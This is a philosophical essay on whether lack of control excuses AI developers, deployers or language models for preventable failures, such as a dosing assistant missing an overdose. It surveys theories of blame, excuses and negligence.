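# Whether AI failures that were preventable but not under control excuse developers or AI systems from blame

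## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

A preventable AI failure is a wrong or harmful output that an available change to the system's instructions, or to the amount of computation it used, would have made much less likely. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and many automated assistants, can fail in this way because their answers vary with the wording of their instructions and the amount of computation their operators allow, so a better answer may not require a new model. Blame for these failures is hard to place because lack of control is a familiar reason for withholding blame, and it can be offered in defense of both the model and the company that built it. The model did not write its own instructions and usually did not set its own computing budget, while the company did not choose the particular answer that did the harm.

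Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to check medication doses on 100,000 orders a month. The assistant misses 40 dangerous errors a month, and one of them is a tenfold overdose that injures a patient. The same model would miss only 10 if its instructions included one more line telling it to recalculate each dose, and only 4 if it also used five times as much computation.

Two parties besides the assistant were involved. The developer is the company that built the model. The deployer, here the hospital, puts the model to use, writes its instructions and picks its effort level. One company may be both, for instance if the developer sells hospitals a finished dosing product with the instructions included.

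### Blame and the ways out of it

Blame, in the sense that matters here, is a response to a moral agent for something wrong or objectionable in what the agent did or is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sets aside the purely causal sense, in which a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour, as nearly all philosophers do. Philosophers disagree about what the response consists of. Some take it to be a judgment, and others an emotion such as resentment. George Sher takes it to be a judgment combined with a wish that the person had acted otherwise, and several recent writers identify blame by its function, for example protest.

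Whichever account is right, blaming differs from grading. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued in 1961 that marking someone down for poor work is like judging one apple worse than another, and becomes blame only if we also think the person is responsible. A pharmacist can therefore call the dosing assistant unreliable, and get rid of it, without blaming it.

Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) draws the classic contrast between two replies that a person accused of wrongdoing can give. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad. Someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but accepts only partial responsibility, or none. Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, illustrates the difference with a case in which a man rushes at a woman, shouting and waving a samurai sword, and she kills him. If the attack was real, she had good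 reason to use force and can claim a justification. If he was harmless but she had every reason to think otherwise, she has only an excuse. The facts gave her no reason to kill him, but she did what others could reasonably expect of her.

Nobody is likely to justify the missed overdose, but somebody might well defend the settings by arguing that the extra computing was not worth its price. That is a different defense from "we did not control the output".

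An exemption differs from both because, as Edwards describes it, it shows that the standards for responsible agents did not apply at all. The distinction goes back at least to Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment*, which sorts the pleas that soften resentment into two groups. With pleas such as "He didn't know" and "he was pushed", the person remains a fully responsible agent, but others have reason to see this one injury differently. With "He's only a child", they have reason to see the person differently, as someone to manage or train, at least for now. Strawson had human beings in mind, but both kinds of plea have obvious counterparts for the dosing assistant. "It had poor instructions" belongs with the first group, and "It's only a program" belongs with the second. If the second plea succeeds, the quality of the instructions no longer matters to whether the assistant deserves blame.

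It is also possible that no act took place. In a case from Sliwa's *The Power of Excuses*, a murderer drugs you, wraps your unconscious fingers round a gun and pulls the trigger. You need no excuse, because you did not kill anyone. People who disagree about blaming AI disagree partly about whether a program that approves a dose has acted in the relevant sense or was only an instrument, like the gun.

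An excuse can be partial. Sliwa imagines a witness who gives false testimony under police intimidation and so helps to convict an innocent person. The witness acts wrongly, but the pressure changes how others should respond. Philosophers disagree about where excuse ends and justification begins. On the classical view, ignorance, duress and compulsion remove fault, but the act is still wrong. Bruno, in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, argues instead that they bear on whether the act was permissible in the first place. The classical usage is enough for the present question, so an excuse here is a consideration that removes or reduces blame for an act that was still wrong. An exemption is the status of something to which blame does not apply at all.

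Chevarie Cossette (2024) recommends approaching responsibility through these defences, by asking whether the absence of choice, for example, exculpates, and if so whether it justifies, excuses or exempts. Philosophers usually ask instead whether choice is necessary for responsibility. For AI failures, the recommended approach means asking whether the absence of control exculpates developers or AI systems, and in which of these ways for each.

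### Control and knowledge

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes the two conditions philosophers usually set for blame. Under the control condition, a person or system deserves blame for something only if it was sufficiently under their control. Under the epistemic condition, they deserve blame only if they knew, or were in a position to know, what they were doing and what might follow.

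The case for the control condition rests largely on examples. If a woman steps on your toes and you then learn that somebody pushed her, you lose the urge to blame her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) uses this example and formulates a more demanding Control Principle, which holds that people are open to moral assessment only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors they control. On that wording, control comes in degrees, and moral assessment has to discount whatever chance contributed.

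People do not apply the principle consistently in everyday judgments. Two otherwise careful people forget to have their brakes checked, and both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in the road ahead. Most people blame that driver more, although neither driver controlled where the child was. The entry uses the case to show how luck in results affects blame between people. The case also closely parallels running software that one knows, or ought to know, will sometimes fail, because the driver controlled the car's upkeep but not the collision.

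Some philosophers think control requires an actual choice at the time, and others that the ability to do better is enough.

In a stock example about knowledge, John presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. His ignorance seems to excuse him, unless he had thrown away the operating booklet unread or walked past a sign reading "Caution: activates treadmill". In that case he may be to blame for his ignorance and therefore for her injury. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* uses the term "tracing" for explaining blame for an uncontrolled or unwitting event by an earlier choice that met the conditions for blame.

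Writers disagree about how much John had to foresee. Many require only that the harm was reasonably foreseeable, while others require that he actually foresaw it. They also disagree about what he had to foresee. Some say he must have believed that Mary in particular might break an arm, while others say it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. Neither encyclopedia discusses AI, but this second disagreement applies directly to the dosing assistant. Nobody at the developer expected this overdose for this patient, but if its staff knew from testing that the assistant would let some dangerous orders through, they meet the broader requirement.

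Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, formally defines responsibility for AI systems with a control condition, an epistemic condition and a condition that the action caused the outcome. The control condition is very easy to satisfy, because any action that results from the program running correctly counts as under the AI's control. Even a working thermostat would satisfy it. By this standard the assistant controlled the miss, whoever wrote its instructions. But Beckers assumes this standard in order to focus on the other two conditions, and he takes the responsibility he is defining to be weaker than blame. The assistant's lack of control over its instructions matters only if blame requires more control than this standard does.

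### What a language model's output depends on

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same order, submitted twice, may therefore get a warning one time and not the other.

The instructions are text that comes before the case. The model computes its probabilities from all the preceding text, so a single added line can change all of them. An instruction to recalculate makes the model more likely to write out the arithmetic, and its later tokens then depend on that arithmetic too.

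Computing effort includes how much reasoning, if any, a model generates before it answers, how many times an operator runs the same case to compare answers, and whether a separate pass checks the first. Vendors offer part of this as a setting. OpenAI gives developers a scale that runs, depending on the model, from "none" to "max". Lower settings favor speed and low cost, while higher ones favor fuller reasoning and better answers. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, effort also governs how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets through a task before checking in with the user.

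A customer who leaves the setting alone gets the developer's default. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 defaults to no reasoning, while the reasoning models before it default to a medium level. Anthropic's guidance for a generation of models that included Claude Opus 4.6 gave high effort as the default. A hospital that kept the default could therefore get a great deal of checking or very little, depending on the developer's choice.

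The model also affects how much it reasons. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the customer may specify an effort level, but whether the model reasons before answering, and for how long, depends on its own processing of each request. At lower levels, it may skip reasoning on problems it treats as simple. This matters for the dosing assistant because an order with a misplaced decimal point can look like any other order. The claim that a system does not set its own effort is therefore true of the effort level but only partly true of the amount of reasoning.

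### When a failure counts as preventable

Let p be the instructions, c the computing effort, and x the case, here a single medication order. Let f(p, c, x) be the probability that the system fails on x under those settings, since each answer depends partly on chance. The expected number of misses in a month is the sum of f(p, c, x) over all the orders that contain a dangerous error. In the example, that sum is 40 under the hospital's settings, 10 with the new instruction, and 4 with the new instruction and five times the computing effort. We can't tell from these totals how likely either change was to save any one patient.

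A decision-time change is a change to p or c made when the model answers, without retraining. A failure on x is preventable if some available decision-time change makes f much lower. "Much lower" has no exact threshold, but a fall from 40 to 10 clearly counts. "Available" is a bigger problem, because unless it is defined further, every failure is preventable. For example, once investigators know about the overdose, they can write an instruction that contains the correct dose for that patient, which reduces f for that order to almost zero.

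So the change has to be one that a particular party could have made before the order arrived, without knowing which order would go wrong. Let A be the set of instruction and effort settings that, by a given date, the party knew of or could have found with a reasonable amount of work, and could be expected to pay for. The failure on x was preventable for that party if some pair (p′, c′) in A makes f(p′, c′, x) much lower than f(p, c, x).

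The answer can then differ between the developer and the hospital. Suppose the developer's engineers found the recalculation line during testing and told no one. The overdose was then preventable for the developer, but perhaps not for the hospital. If they had printed the line in a guide that the hospital never opened, the hospital's position would be close to John's with his booklet. Cost matters too. Adding the line is nearly free, while fivefold effort raises the computing bill on all 100,000 orders to catch six more errors. A more suspicious assistant may also hold up orders that were fine.

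### What each party did not control

Calling the missed overdose "uncontrolled" can mean that the assistant did not control the conditions it ran under, or that the developer and the hospital did not control the output. The assistant did not set p, and it did not set c except for the share of reasoning it allots within the level someone else picked. The hospital wrote p and either chose c or left it at the developer's default. Together, the developer and the hospital fixed the probability of failure, and chance determined whether the failure occurred.

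Lack of control might excuse both the system and the developer. If the hospital also has an excuse, nobody is to blame for a harm to the patient that one more line of text would probably have prevented. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Lack of control might instead excuse only the system, because someone else chose its instructions, and leave the developer to answer for a risk it knowingly shipped. It might excuse only the developer and leave the blame with a piece of software. An argument leads to this strange-sounding result if it holds that the ability to do better is control enough and that the assistant had that ability. Or lack of control might excuse neither. In each case the system could still be exempt from blame, for reasons unrelated to its lack of control over its instructions.

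## Philosophical arguments about human lapses: does "could have done better" amount to control?

People also fail in ways they had the ability to avoid but did not control at the time. They forget appointments, overlook warning lights and drive past the exit they meant to take. Such a failure is a slip if the person meant well. Philosophers disagree about whether people deserve blame for slips, largely because they disagree about what control is.

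The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the epistemic condition retells a story by George Sher that many writers use as a test case. On a very hot day, Alessandra drives to pick up her children from school and leaves the family dog in the van, because the pick-up has never taken long. This time, a dispute over misbehaviour and a badly judged punishment keeps her at the school for several hours, and she forgets the dog. When she and the children return, the dog is unconscious from the heat.

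Alessandra seems to be to blame, but it is hard to say what for. She never decided to leave the dog for hours, and nothing suggests she cared too little about it. Leaving it for a few minutes does not seem wrong, and she could not have predicted the delay. By stipulation, the upset at the school was not severe enough to excuse her.

"I just didn't think" rarely works as a defense in ordinary life. Greenberg's *What Does It Say About Me?* quotes an exchange that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined, in which one person says this about a broken vase and another answers, "But you should have thought." Hart expected most people to side with the second speaker.

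Murray's *Responsibility and Vigilance* describes a conflict between the view, held by many philosophers, that responsibility requires control and the fact that some people seem responsible without exercising any. A philosopher can deny that Alessandra is to blame, deny that blame requires control, or argue that she had control after all.

### Volitionism and the search for a knowing choice

Volitionists deny that she is to blame, unless she made a knowing choice at some point. Michael Zimmerman published the main argument in 1997, and Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy have defended versions of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it roughly as follows.

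1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance deserves blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. Nobody can decide at will what to believe, so people can be to blame for their ignorance only through an earlier act or omission that caused it and that they did control.
3. The earlier act has to meet the same conditions as any other act. The person must have known at the time that it was wrong.
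4. If the person did not know, they were ignorant then too, and we have to look for a still earlier act.

The search can end only at something the person did while consciously believing that it was wrong, all things considered. Philosophers call acting against one's own judgment akrasia. If the argument is sound, every blameworthy act is either akratic or the result of an akratic act.

John, for example, pressed the treadmill button after throwing away the booklet that explained it. Most people would blame him for discarding the booklet and ask nothing more. A volitionist asks whether he knew that discarding it was wrong. If he assumed it contained nothing important, the volitionist does not yet blame him, but asks how he came to assume that.

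Volitionists count people as ignorant if they lack a conscious true belief at the moment they act. Alessandra could have told anyone who asked where the dog was, but she did not think of it for hours, so on this view she was ignorant and has an excuse. She would lose the excuse if, for example, she had thought that she ought to set an alarm on her phone and had not bothered, but nothing like that happened.

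This is a strict form of tracing, which other philosophers also use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes direct responsibility, where a person meets every condition for responsibility at the time, from derivative responsibility, where they met some of the conditions only at a suitable earlier time. Writers disagree about which earlier events count. Volitionists accept only knowing wrongdoing. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless also accept a moment when the person knew they risked forgetting something important, even if they did not think it was wrong to take that risk. Others accept an earlier lapse that the person never noticed. Tracing therefore moves the question of control to an earlier time, for a person or a company, but does not settle how much control the earlier event must involve.

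Volitionists apply the argument well beyond lapses, holding that ignorance of right and wrong excuses in the same way as ignorance of facts. On this view, a man whose society taught him that he may hurt women who threaten his pride has an excuse, unless he knowingly refused to question what he had learned. Rosen extends this to people who know that an act is morally wrong but believe that self-interest sometimes matters more. People are then directly to blame only when they do what they consciously believe they ought not, on balance, to do.

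Zimmerman and Levy think that few wrongs begin with someone seeing that they should take some precaution against ignorance, judging that skipping it would be wrong, and skipping it anyway. Rosen emphasizes how hard such cases are to detect. From outside, someone who defies a firm judgment looks like someone who lost confidence in it and talked themselves into thinking the other option just as reasonable. We cannot always tell the two apart in our own case. If either point is right, most everyday blame is unwarranted.

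Most philosophers think that an argument with this result must contain a mistake, and many think the mistake is requiring conscious belief. If only conscious beliefs counted, people could avoid blame by taking care not to think about whether they were doing wrong. Zimmerman defends the requirement by arguing that nobody can act on a belief, or in defiance of it, unless it is conscious, so an unconscious belief plays no part in the person's reasons. His critics reply with everyday examples, such as someone who decides to go to the park because she needs a break. She also believes, without thinking about it at the time, that the park is pleasant and that her friends often go there, and the critics argue that these beliefs surely contribute to her decision.

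Philosophers who accept dormant beliefs, which people hold even when they aren't thinking of them, can blame many people who forget. On this view, Alessandra believed all along that the dog was in the van. *A Capacitarian Account of Culpability for Negligence* (Rudy-Hiller, 2022) describes a similar case from Douglas Husak, in which a mother leaves her baby in the bath to answer the phone and forgets the baby as the call goes on. Husak calls her reckless because she never stopped believing that the baby was in the bath, although lawyers normally use that word for people who consciously disregard a risk.

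However, having a dormant belief does little to restore a person's control over a lapse. Levy argued in 2009 that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they can do by explicit reasoning, and that nobody can reason from a belief they are unaware of. Alessandra could not have chosen to remember the dog, because to do so she would already have had to be thinking of it. Levy later accepted that beliefs need not be conscious at the time, so the requirement of conscious belief has lost support even among volitionists.

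Rosen and Zimmerman also answer, more bluntly, that a sound theory should correct our intuitions about blame. That is reasonable if the theory's premises are more certain than the intuitions, but the premise that only conscious beliefs count is not obviously more certain than the judgment that some careless people deserve blame.

### The capacitarian view: ability and a fair chance

Most capacitarians try to keep both the control condition and the judgment that people like Alessandra are to blame by arguing that she did have control. Hart gave an early version in the 1960s, on which careless people are to blame if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to take care. In Rudy-Hiller's version, people have direct control over something if and only if they have the mental and practical abilities to bring it about and a fair opportunity to use them. They can have this control without exercising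 it. He compares people who do this to a goalkeeper who lets in an easy ball of a kind he has often caught, when nothing about the conditions or his form explains the mistake. Teammates and fans hold the goalkeeper responsible because he had everything he needed to stop the ball.

Rudy-Hiller's main example is Jim, who forgets his car's annual check-up and drives for several weeks with poor brakes. Jim has remembered the check-up in other years, and he remembers tax day and his dentist appointments. He can foresee what bad brakes might do, recognize that this gives him a moral reason to act, and get the car to a mechanic. Nothing like overwhelming grief or a brain injury made these abilities unusually hard to use. On Rudy-Hiller's account, Jim therefore had control over whether he took the car in and is directly to blame for not doing so, although he never made a knowing choice. His blame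 for the dangerous driving derives from that omission, and blame need not be traced back any further.

On this account, a person is negligent only if they breached a duty of care. Suppose an office worker plugs in a coffee maker, and a fault that no layperson could have found blacks out the building and destroys several important files. She caused the harm unwittingly but was not negligent, because nobody has a duty to inspect appliances before plugging them in.

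Rudy-Hiller considers an opportunity fair when the usual obstacles to using an ability are absent or slight. He judges this partly by psychological evidence about how often people fail in such circumstances. Fairness therefore comes in degrees, and so does blame. If most people in a crisis like Alessandra's would forget the dog, she had a poor opportunity to remember it and deserves less blame than the story first suggests.

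A volitionist will object that control matters only when someone exercises it. Rudy-Hiller admits that he has no decisive argument against this, and argues instead that refusing blame for lapses has unwelcome consequences. Following Joseph Raz, he points out that someone who rejects blame because he "simply forgot" can seem to be saying that his memory is not up to ordinary duties. Most people would rather accept the blame. Someone who attributed every lapse to a faulty mechanism in his head would also, to be consistent, have to refuse credit for his witty remarks. These are good reasons to keep blaming people for lapses, but they do not show that people deserve the blame, which is what volitionists doubt.

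Sher, another capacitarian, gives up the control condition. He requires that the person could and should have been aware of the problem, and that the failure came from features that make them who they are, such as how they associate ideas and how fast they think. On his view, Alessandra forgot the dog because she is devoted to her children and anxious about conflict, so the lapse is hers even though neither trait is a moral fault. The philosopher Angela Smith objects that this merely causal link cannot justify blame. She thinks a lapse must also be rationally connected to the person's judgments about what matters.

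Randolph Clarke keeps the control condition but holds that a person can be culpable for an omission even if the forgetting that led to it was only faulty, not culpable. Rudy-Hiller replies that the right response to a mere fault is admonition, such as "you shouldn't be that way", and that if negligence rested on such faults, blaming people for it would amount to criticizing their characters.

*Vigilance and Control* (Murray and Vargas 2020) argues that lapses matter beyond individual accidents. Very few people set out to become procrastinators or racists, and these traits develop partly through what people fail to notice or do. Good traits depend on inattention too. For example, a good partner ignores certain temptations. Murray holds that people have a capacity for vigilance, which makes them aware of relevant considerations and gives them direct control over how aware they are.

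In 2019 Rudy-Hiller himself raised a serious objection to this approach. In his example, which comes from Santiago Amaya and John Doris, a mother unexpectedly takes over the day-care run from her husband. The baby is quiet, and she misses the exit and drives to work as usual, leaving the baby in a hot car for hours. She has never forgotten before, and nothing extraordinary interferes with her memory. She has the capacity and the opportunity to remember, so on the capacitarian view she has control.

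Rudy-Hiller argued that the mother lacked the kind of control that blame requires. People deserve blame only for what we could reasonably have expected them to avoid. To avoid a lapse, they have to manage their attention, which they can do only if they know that they might lapse and how to prevent it. Nothing had warned her that a last-minute swap on a familiar road made forgetting more likely, and she was entitled to rely on her memory. She had the capacity to remember, but she did not control whether she exercised it that morning. Her past successes do not show that she had this control, because on those days the couple had arranged in advance that she would drive.

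He concluded that people typically don't deserve blame for slips. Other kinds of blame, which don't depend on what people deserve, might still be appropriate. A capacitarian can answer that nobody needs a past scare to know that driving a baby somewhere takes attention. The mother did know this, but only in the same dormant way that she knew the baby was in the car. To act on the knowledge, she would first have had to notice that her mind had wandered.

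Rudy-Hiller's papers are not completely consistent. In 2017 he defended the capacitarian definition of control and applied it to ignorance. In 2019 he denied that capacity and opportunity are enough. In 2022 he returned to his 2017 definition to explain blame for negligence, without citing the 2019 paper. The topics of the 2019 and 2022 papers do differ formally, because his 2019 definition of slips excludes lapses that a reasonably prudent person would have taken steps to prevent, whereas negligence involves a breach of a duty of care.

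But Jim's breach was forgetting the check-up, and he did nothing careless before that. If the mother's good memory gave her no control over whether she remembered the baby, it is hard to see how Jim's gave him control over whether he remembered the car. One difference might be that most people know they are liable to forget annual appointments. Rudy-Hiller cannot appeal to this difference in the 2022 account, which describes negligent people as unaware of the risk at every relevant earlier time. The 2019 objection therefore still applies to that account, at least for blame that people deserve.

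### Quality of will: what a lapse expresses

T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith, Matthew Talbert and Nomy Arpaly base blame on quality of will, the regard or disregard for others that an act expresses, rather than on control. They develop Strawson's idea that resentment responds to quality of will. In their view, people deserve blame for a wrong that arises from a lack of proper concern for other people's morally significant interests. *Excuse without Exculpation* (Sliwa 2020) quotes Scanlon's account, on which blaming someone means claiming that their action reveals attitudes that impair their relations with others. It matters much less whether they could have avoided having those attitudes. An ancient slaveholder who never had occasion to question slavery still showed contempt for a slave by beating him.

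To apply this approach to a slip, we have to ask why the person slipped. A babysitter might forget a child's allergy and serve the wrong food because the parents' instructions bored her, or because the child's brother had just cut his hand. She didn't choose to forget in either case, but in the first she seems to have cared too little.

Even so, most quality-of-will theorists, including Talbert and Arpaly, think an act expresses disregard only if the person knew what they were doing and what would probably follow. On their view, both babysitters have an excuse, and so does Alessandra. Smith disagrees, arguing that forgetting a friend's birthday, for instance, can deserve blame because it can show that one cares too little about the friend. Her view supports blaming the bored babysitter but not Alessandra, who forgot the dog because she was preoccupied with her children's trouble at school.

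William FitzPatrick instead bases blame on bad habits of thought. He imagines Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who sincerely believes his practices are permissible. FitzPatrick blames Potter if he could reasonably have learned better but failed to because of vices such as laziness or arrogance. Levy replies that Potter does not see these traits as vices, so he has no reason of his own to correct them. Alessandra showed no such vice in any case.

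Critics of quality-of-will views, including Levy and FitzPatrick, argue that they neglect the connection between blame and desert. Blame can bring anger and worse treatment, and people seem to deserve these only if we could reasonably have expected better of them. Talbert sees nothing unfair in blaming someone who knowingly and deliberately hurt us, even if they could not have been expected to recognize that it was wrong. That is a strong reply for the slaveholder, who knew that he was hurting someone, but it does not help justify blame for forgetting, because people who forget do not cause harm deliberately.

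It is also hard to infer how much a person cares from one lapse. Talbert and Levy suspect that we often infer a lack of concern from the bad outcome and then blame the person for it. If they are right, Alessandra seems blameworthy mainly because the dog collapsed.

### Performance mistakes

Amaya and Doris think that a person can be to blame for a slip without any bad choice or bad attitude. Amaya writes in *Agency and Mistakes* that agents with sensible beliefs and intentions can still go wrong in turning them into action. Suppose you decide in the morning to have a milkshake at lunch. At noon, still thinking about the paper you are writing, you walk out of habit to the place with the salad bar, and you remember the milkshake only after you have eaten. You never changed your mind, and nothing was wrong with your intention or your habit.

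Amaya calls this a performance mistake. He contrasts it with the mistakes that philosophers usually discuss, such as Hamlet's stabbing of Polonius through a tapestry. Hamlet had a false belief about who was there. In the lunch case, you had no such false belief, but you failed to carry out your intention.

People accused of a mistake often deny that they fell short of a reasonable standard, for example by saying the task was too hard. Others deny that the failure was an exercise of their agency, for example by saying they couldn't help it. Neither defense fits slips well. You acted when you walked to the salad bar, and you fell short of your own plan. Amaya adds that the absence of ill will does not settle whether someone deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Amaya and Doris among those who would call Alessandra's omission a culpable mistake.

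Matt King doubts that anyone can explain blame for negligence without a special rule. In clear cases of responsibility, he argues, we point to something in the person's mind, such as awareness that they might do harm, whereas in cases of negligence we point to a lack of awareness. Rudy-Hiller replies that a deliberate wrongdoer and a forgetful one are both responsible because they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to do better, and that we blame the deliberate one more because we see more ill will.

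This makes the explanation uniform, but it does not show that failing to use an ability is enough for moral blame. Amaya says that abilities create reasonable expectations, which give us standards for evaluating what people do. Falling below a standard justifies a negative evaluation, but Smart distinguishes this from blame. For example, fans blame Rudy-Hiller's goalkeeper only in a sporting sense. Alessandra's lack of a recognized excuse does not settle the matter either, because volitionists and capacitarians disagree about whether lacking control over using an ability is itself an excuse.

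### What "could have" means

"Alessandra could have remembered the dog" has several meanings, depending on what we hold fixed when we imagine her remembering it. On the weakest reading, it means only that her remembering was possible, which is not enough for blame. For example, a man can in this sense refuse to rob a bank when someone threatens to kill his wife, but he has no fair opportunity to refuse.

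A more demanding reading is that she would have remembered if she had chosen to. This test works for running a mile, but nobody remembers something simply by choosing to. Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd, who deny that people are to blame for negligence, therefore ask what else would have had to be different for the person to notice the danger. Perhaps he would have had to be less selfish, stupid, weak-willed or clumsy. Each of these changes concerns the kind of person he is. Moore and Hurd conclude that when we say a negligent person could have noticed, we are really criticizing his character, and that bad character alone does not make someone blameworthy.

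Rudy-Hiller argues that we can say someone could have done better without imagining a different person. A dedicated and attentive goalkeeper can miss an easy ball, and it can still be true that he could have caught it, exactly as he was. To know whether someone had an ability, we can look at how they would perform across a suitable range of situations, without changing their character.

Whether Alessandra could have remembered the dog depends on which situations we consider. Suppose she remembers it on 199 of every 200 ordinary afternoons, but on only 1 in 20 afternoons with an upset like this one. She could easily have remembered if we consider ordinary afternoons, but hardly if we hold the upset fixed. Both statements are true, and the meaning of "could have" doesn't determine which to use. Levy presses this point against Sher. Alessandra may lack the capacity to remember if we consider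 only situations much like the actual one, but nearly everyone has it if a single imagined success is enough. The same choice arises for a language model, whose instructions we can hold fixed or vary.

Clarke, and Rudy-Hiller in 2017, look at past performance instead. That evidence is imperfect too, because someone with a good record may have lost the ability since, and someone with a bad record may have a good memory but not care enough to use it.

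If we also hold fixed everything in Alessandra's mind at the school, she could have remembered only if something she was already thinking of might have led her to think of the dog. Volitionists mean something close to this when they ask what a person could have done by reasoning. Capacitarians instead hold her abilities fixed and let her thoughts vary, so for them "she could have remembered" means that her memory is reliable in conditions reasonably like these.

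Levy argues that this kind of reliability cannot support blame. If people do not control whether a capacity works on a given occasion, then whether it works is a matter of chance, and we cannot reasonably expect what depends on chance. But "expect" is also ambiguous. We can reasonably expect a reliable train to arrive on time, meaning that we predict it will. Levy must mean "expect" in the sense of demanding something of a person, and being able to predict that people will succeed does not by itself entitle us to blame them when they fail.

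"Could have done better" amounts to control in the capacitarian sense, which requires a dependable ability and a decent chance to use it. That is enough to justify criticism and to ask for more care next time. But Rudy-Hiller's 2019 argument gives good reason to think that a person deserves anger only if they also had some warning that a lapse was likely and some means of preventing it.

### Excuses that reduce blame

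Much of this debate assumes that an excuse removes blame entirely. Rosen, for example, defines an excuse as a consideration that defeats the presumption of blameworthiness. Sliwa argues that excuses come in different strengths. A debilitating migraine is a better excuse for missing a friend's party than a slight headache. People also ask for forgiveness while explaining that an appointment slipped their mind, though there would be nothing to forgive if the excuse removed all the blame.

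For Sliwa, the larger a wrong's "normative footprint", the more the wrongdoer is to blame. The footprint consists of the changes the wrong makes to what people owe one another and may feel. A wrong can create duties to apologize, explain or compensate, give the victim a right to be angry, oblige the wrongdoer to feel remorse, and permit others to withdraw their trust. An excuse makes the footprint smaller. If you break a promise to bake a cake because you had to look after a sick toddler, you may owe a sincere apology but not a pan of brownies to make up for it. Sliwa claims only that we can often say who is more to blame for a given wrong, not that we can put a number on it.

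To test whether something excuses, she compares two versions of the same wrong. Her main examples concern moral ignorance. In one, a journalist deceives her family about a dangerous trip because a trusted friend wrongly told her that the deception was permissible. In the second version, the friend advises her correctly and she deceives them anyway. Her family has a right to feel more betrayed in the second version.

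Sliwa mentions slips only in passing, but the same test works for Alessandra. Suppose she had remembered the dog after an hour and decided that the dispute mattered more. Her children would have reason to be furious and to doubt for a long time whether she should look after an animal. Since she actually forgot, she owes them an explanation and an apology and should take precautions, but lasting distrust would be out of proportion. On this comparison, the slip is a partial excuse.

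Someone who faints and breaks a neighbour's vase may owe an apology and perhaps a new vase, although nobody should blame them for fainting. A volitionist can likewise agree that Alessandra should apologize and make amends, while denying that anyone has a right to be angry with her. Sliwa's account still helps, because it separates the duties most parties could accept from the anger they disagree about.

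The table applies each position to Alessandra's case.

| Position | When a person is to blame for a lapse | Alessandra |
|---|---|---|
| Volitionism | The lapse traces back to something they consciously believed was wrong | Has an excuse |
| Dormant-belief views | They believed the relevant facts, even if not consciously | Probably to blame, since she knew where the dog was |
| Capacitarian view | They had the ability and a fair opportunity to do better | To blame, if the upset left her a fair opportunity |
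| Rudy-Hiller's 2019 view | They also knew of the risk of lapsing and how to prevent it | Has an excuse from deserved blame, if nothing had warned her |
| Quality of will | The lapse expresses disregard; most versions also require awareness of the facts | Has an excuse |
| Performance mistakes (Amaya and Doris) | They failed to carry out sound intentions and had no recognized excuse | To blame |
| Graded excuses (Sliwa) | Depends on the theory of blame, but an excuse may only reduce the blame | Less to blame than if she had left the dog knowingly |

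## Arguments about AI systems: can a system be blamed for a failure it could not steer away from?

The dosing assistant needs an excuse only if it can be blameworthy. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two views on whether AI systems can be blameworthy. Some writers think a system with a complex enough organization could have the capacities for moral agency, such as rationality and normative judgment. Sceptics think current systems are not moral agents because they lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

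### The case for exemption

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not morally responsible for what they do. He holds that moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments, meaning one whose actions express a stance that it can justify, answer for or repudiate. Deliberately deceiving a friend expresses such a stance, while causing harm during an epileptic seizure does not. Such an agent needs thoughts that are about the world for the agent itself, which philosophers call intrinsic intentionality, and it must be able to take its actions as its own. Keshet equates this kind of agency with the free will that responsibility requires. He argues that language models have neither capacity, so responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

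A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people use the thermometer to measure it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Keshet thinks a model's words also get their meaning from the people who use them, because the model has learned statistical patterns among words without access to what the words refer to. On this view, the dosing assistant's "approved" would be a malfunction rather than a mistake.

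Keshet also considers features of language models that look like choice. The software picks tokens partly at random, which makes an output unpredictable but does not give it an author. Reasoning models can generate several lines of argument and keep the most common answer, but he argues that they still do not recognize any of those arguments as a reason.

His point about randomness is sound and applies to preventable failures. That the assistant might have flagged the overdose on another run does not show that it could have chosen to flag it. His wider conclusion is less secure because it relies partly on an account of training as next-token prediction, in which sampling plays no part. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model samples answers during training and the better-scoring ones become more likely. This does not give a model commitments, but it weakens the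 inference from how models learn to what they lack.

The blogger timfduffy, in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, thinks that models easily meet the requirement to take reasons into account, since people can persuade a model to accept a proposition and better arguments are more persuasive. Keshet would answer that the model must also regard the arguments as reasons from a standpoint of its own. A model's behavior could not settle this disagreement, because Keshet allows that a model may behave just as a reasoning agent would.

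Another approach does not require the inner standpoint. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that we can attribute free will on pragmatic grounds. According to *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control, but not consciousness. Frank Martela, in a paper whose abstract Neuroscience News reprints, argues that language models combined with memory, planning and execution units have free will in this functional sense. *The Pragmatist Approach* objects that such attributions confuse free will with functional autonomy and let developers deflect blame onto their products.

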